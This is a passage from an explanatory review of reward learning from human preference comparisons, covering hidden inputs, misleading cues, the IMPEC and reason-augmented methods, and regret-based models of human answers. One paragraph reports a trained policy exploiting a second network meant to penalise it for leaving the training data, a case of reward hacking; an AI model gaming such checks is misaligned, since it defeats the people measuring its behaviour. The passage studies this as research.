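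Errors caused by hidden information are harder to fix. In a version of the feeding task where the network received all the information the reward depended on, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers hid the food from the network, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, also without information about the food. So a robot may have enough information to act well but too little to learn what makes the behaviour good. This is representation error, as with the network that couldn't distinguish open cups from closed ones.

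A larger network doesn't reliably reduce these errors. In one comparison, the larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the behaviour that its policy produced, so a designer who checked only the training data would have picked the wrong network.

### New situations and more of the same

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes still when the agent stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water accompanies success, but the water also becomes still if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place or the key is usually yellow, and this changes in testing.

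With 300 comparisons, ordinary training found the right reward with some random seeds and the misleading one with others. On a task with a row of lava, it averaged a return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The researchers' own method, IMPEC, picks the movement whose position in a ranking would be most informative for training the network, and has people compare it with others until its position is clear. Its comparisons with the rest of the ranking then follow without further questions. IMPEC averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. In a larger test with 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary training six times, but that difference could be due to chance.

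More labels did help here, because the cues in these tasks were imperfect and a larger random sample contained more counterexamples. Ordinary training still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, and became as consistent as IMPEC with 1,500. The researchers describe this as ten times the data, but they count only the 150 comparisons that IMPEC started with. IMPEC used another 150 for ranking, so ordinary training used five times as much data.

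If a misleading cue always predicts the right answer in the training data, collecting more of the same data won't add examples where the cue fails. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube is always red when the task is picking and always blue when the task is placing. A network that receives the task as an input can therefore get every training answer right using colour alone. The table shows how often the network chose correctly after the researchers swapped the colours.

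| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking, comparisons only | 57% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| Picking, with reasons | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Placing, comparisons only | 67% | 76% | 82% | 77% |
| Placing, with reasons | 75% | 85% | 94% | 92% |

The network was nearly always right on the original colours, so the first plot would have shown no problem. With ten times as many comparisons, it improved by only 10 to 12 points on the swapped colours.

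For the rows with reasons, each answer came with an explanation, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the explanation into a direction in the network's internal representation. Training makes the part of each movement's representation along that direction account for the preference, and pushes the rest to score the same for both movements. Reasons for a quarter of the comparisons worked almost as well as reasons for all of them (78% correct for picking, compared with 82%). A program wrote the reasons and always gave the right one, which people might not do.

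Adding tasks with other colour pairings helped too. With camera images and 500 comparisons per task, networks trained on one task at a time were right for 17% of swapped pairs in picking and 5% in pulling, so they were relying almost entirely on colour. Training one network on four tasks together raised these figures to 53% and 59%, though some of that gain may come from having four times as many labels. With simulator readings and the total held at 4,000 labels, the gain from variety was modest: going from two tasks to four raised accuracy from 69% to 71% for picking and from 77% to 84% for placing. Reasons helped much more, raising accuracy with images and four tasks to at least 96% on every task.

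*CIVIL* (2025), a method for robots that learn to imitate people from camera images, is based on the same reasoning. If a misleading correlation appears in every demonstration, more demonstrations like them can't reveal the cause, so the method has people put physical markers on the objects that matter and describe the task in words.

Training a network to ignore certain inputs can also make its learning curve steeper. On average, the language-conditioned network that Hwang and colleagues used as a baseline needed 4.7 times more demonstrations than their masking method, which only discourages the network from using the masked inputs. A stricter version that deleted those inputs did poorly with masks from a language model, which were sometimes wrong, especially with more demonstrations. More data can't remove the error caused by deleting an input that matters, but enough data can correct the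 mistake if the mask only discourages the input's use.

Collecting labels during training doesn't always work, even though it should provide new situations automatically because people see whatever the current policy does. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten movements from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the old ones, and retrained both the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policies stayed poor. They call the experiment preliminary, and each round included only a little retraining. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, using a second network to detect when it did. The policy exploited that network as well, and performance got worse.

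### When the answers themselves are misleading

More labels average out random slips but not systematic errors. One kind of systematic error comes from the program's assumption about how people answer. Suppose an agent is ten steps from its goal and loses one point per step. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50–50 split, but most people would choose A.

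Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much it lowers the best total reward the agent can still achieve. Clip A has no regret. Clip B has a regret of 4 because it uses two steps and leaves the agent twelve steps from the goal, which lowers the best total from −10 to −14. With regret in place of summed reward, the formula gives A a 98% chance of being preferred.

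A program that assumes people add up rewards can only fit the preference for A by giving steps towards the goal a higher reward than steps away from it, although the true reward for both is equal. More answers only increase its confidence in this error. Knox and colleagues prove that the summed-reward model may fail to identify the reward even with infinitely many answers, for example when people never make mistakes or when each clip is a single step long. With exact regret and unlimited data, a program that uses the regret model can recover a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward. In a grid task with real people, the regret model also predicted answers better and led to better policies than the summed-reward model. However, the regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

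This error affects both kinds of learner, and a held-out test may miss it because the test labels reflect the same habit. A better check is to ask people to judge the robot's complete behaviour, so they can see the outcome instead of guessing what happens after the clip ends.

### Sorting the costs

| Cost | What happens with more labels | What else reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain weights on a feature list | shrinks | better-chosen questions |
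| Uncertain features inside a network | shrinks, usually more slowly | pretraining, fewer irrelevant inputs |
| Confounded feature | shrinks only if the labels cover situations where cause and correlation come apart | stated reasons, removing the misleading input |
| Feature missing from the list | fixed | writing or teaching the feature |
| Information missing from a network's input | fixed | another sensor or input |
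| Systematic human error | fixed | a different question or answer model |
| Design time | fixed | reusing the features for more tasks or users |

When the plots are ambiguous, a small experiment can show which row applies. The team collects two equal batches of new comparisons, one from situations already in the data and one from different situations, for example with the laptop on the other side of the table or the person standing somewhere new. It then retrains the reward with each batch separately and tests both versions on further comparisons from the new situations. If the two batches help about equally, the problem is estimation error, and the team can use whichever labels are easiest to collect. If only the varied batch helps, the reward probably relied on a confounded feature. If neither helps and the batches were large enough to show a difference, the team would do better to work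 on the features, the inputs or the wording of the question.
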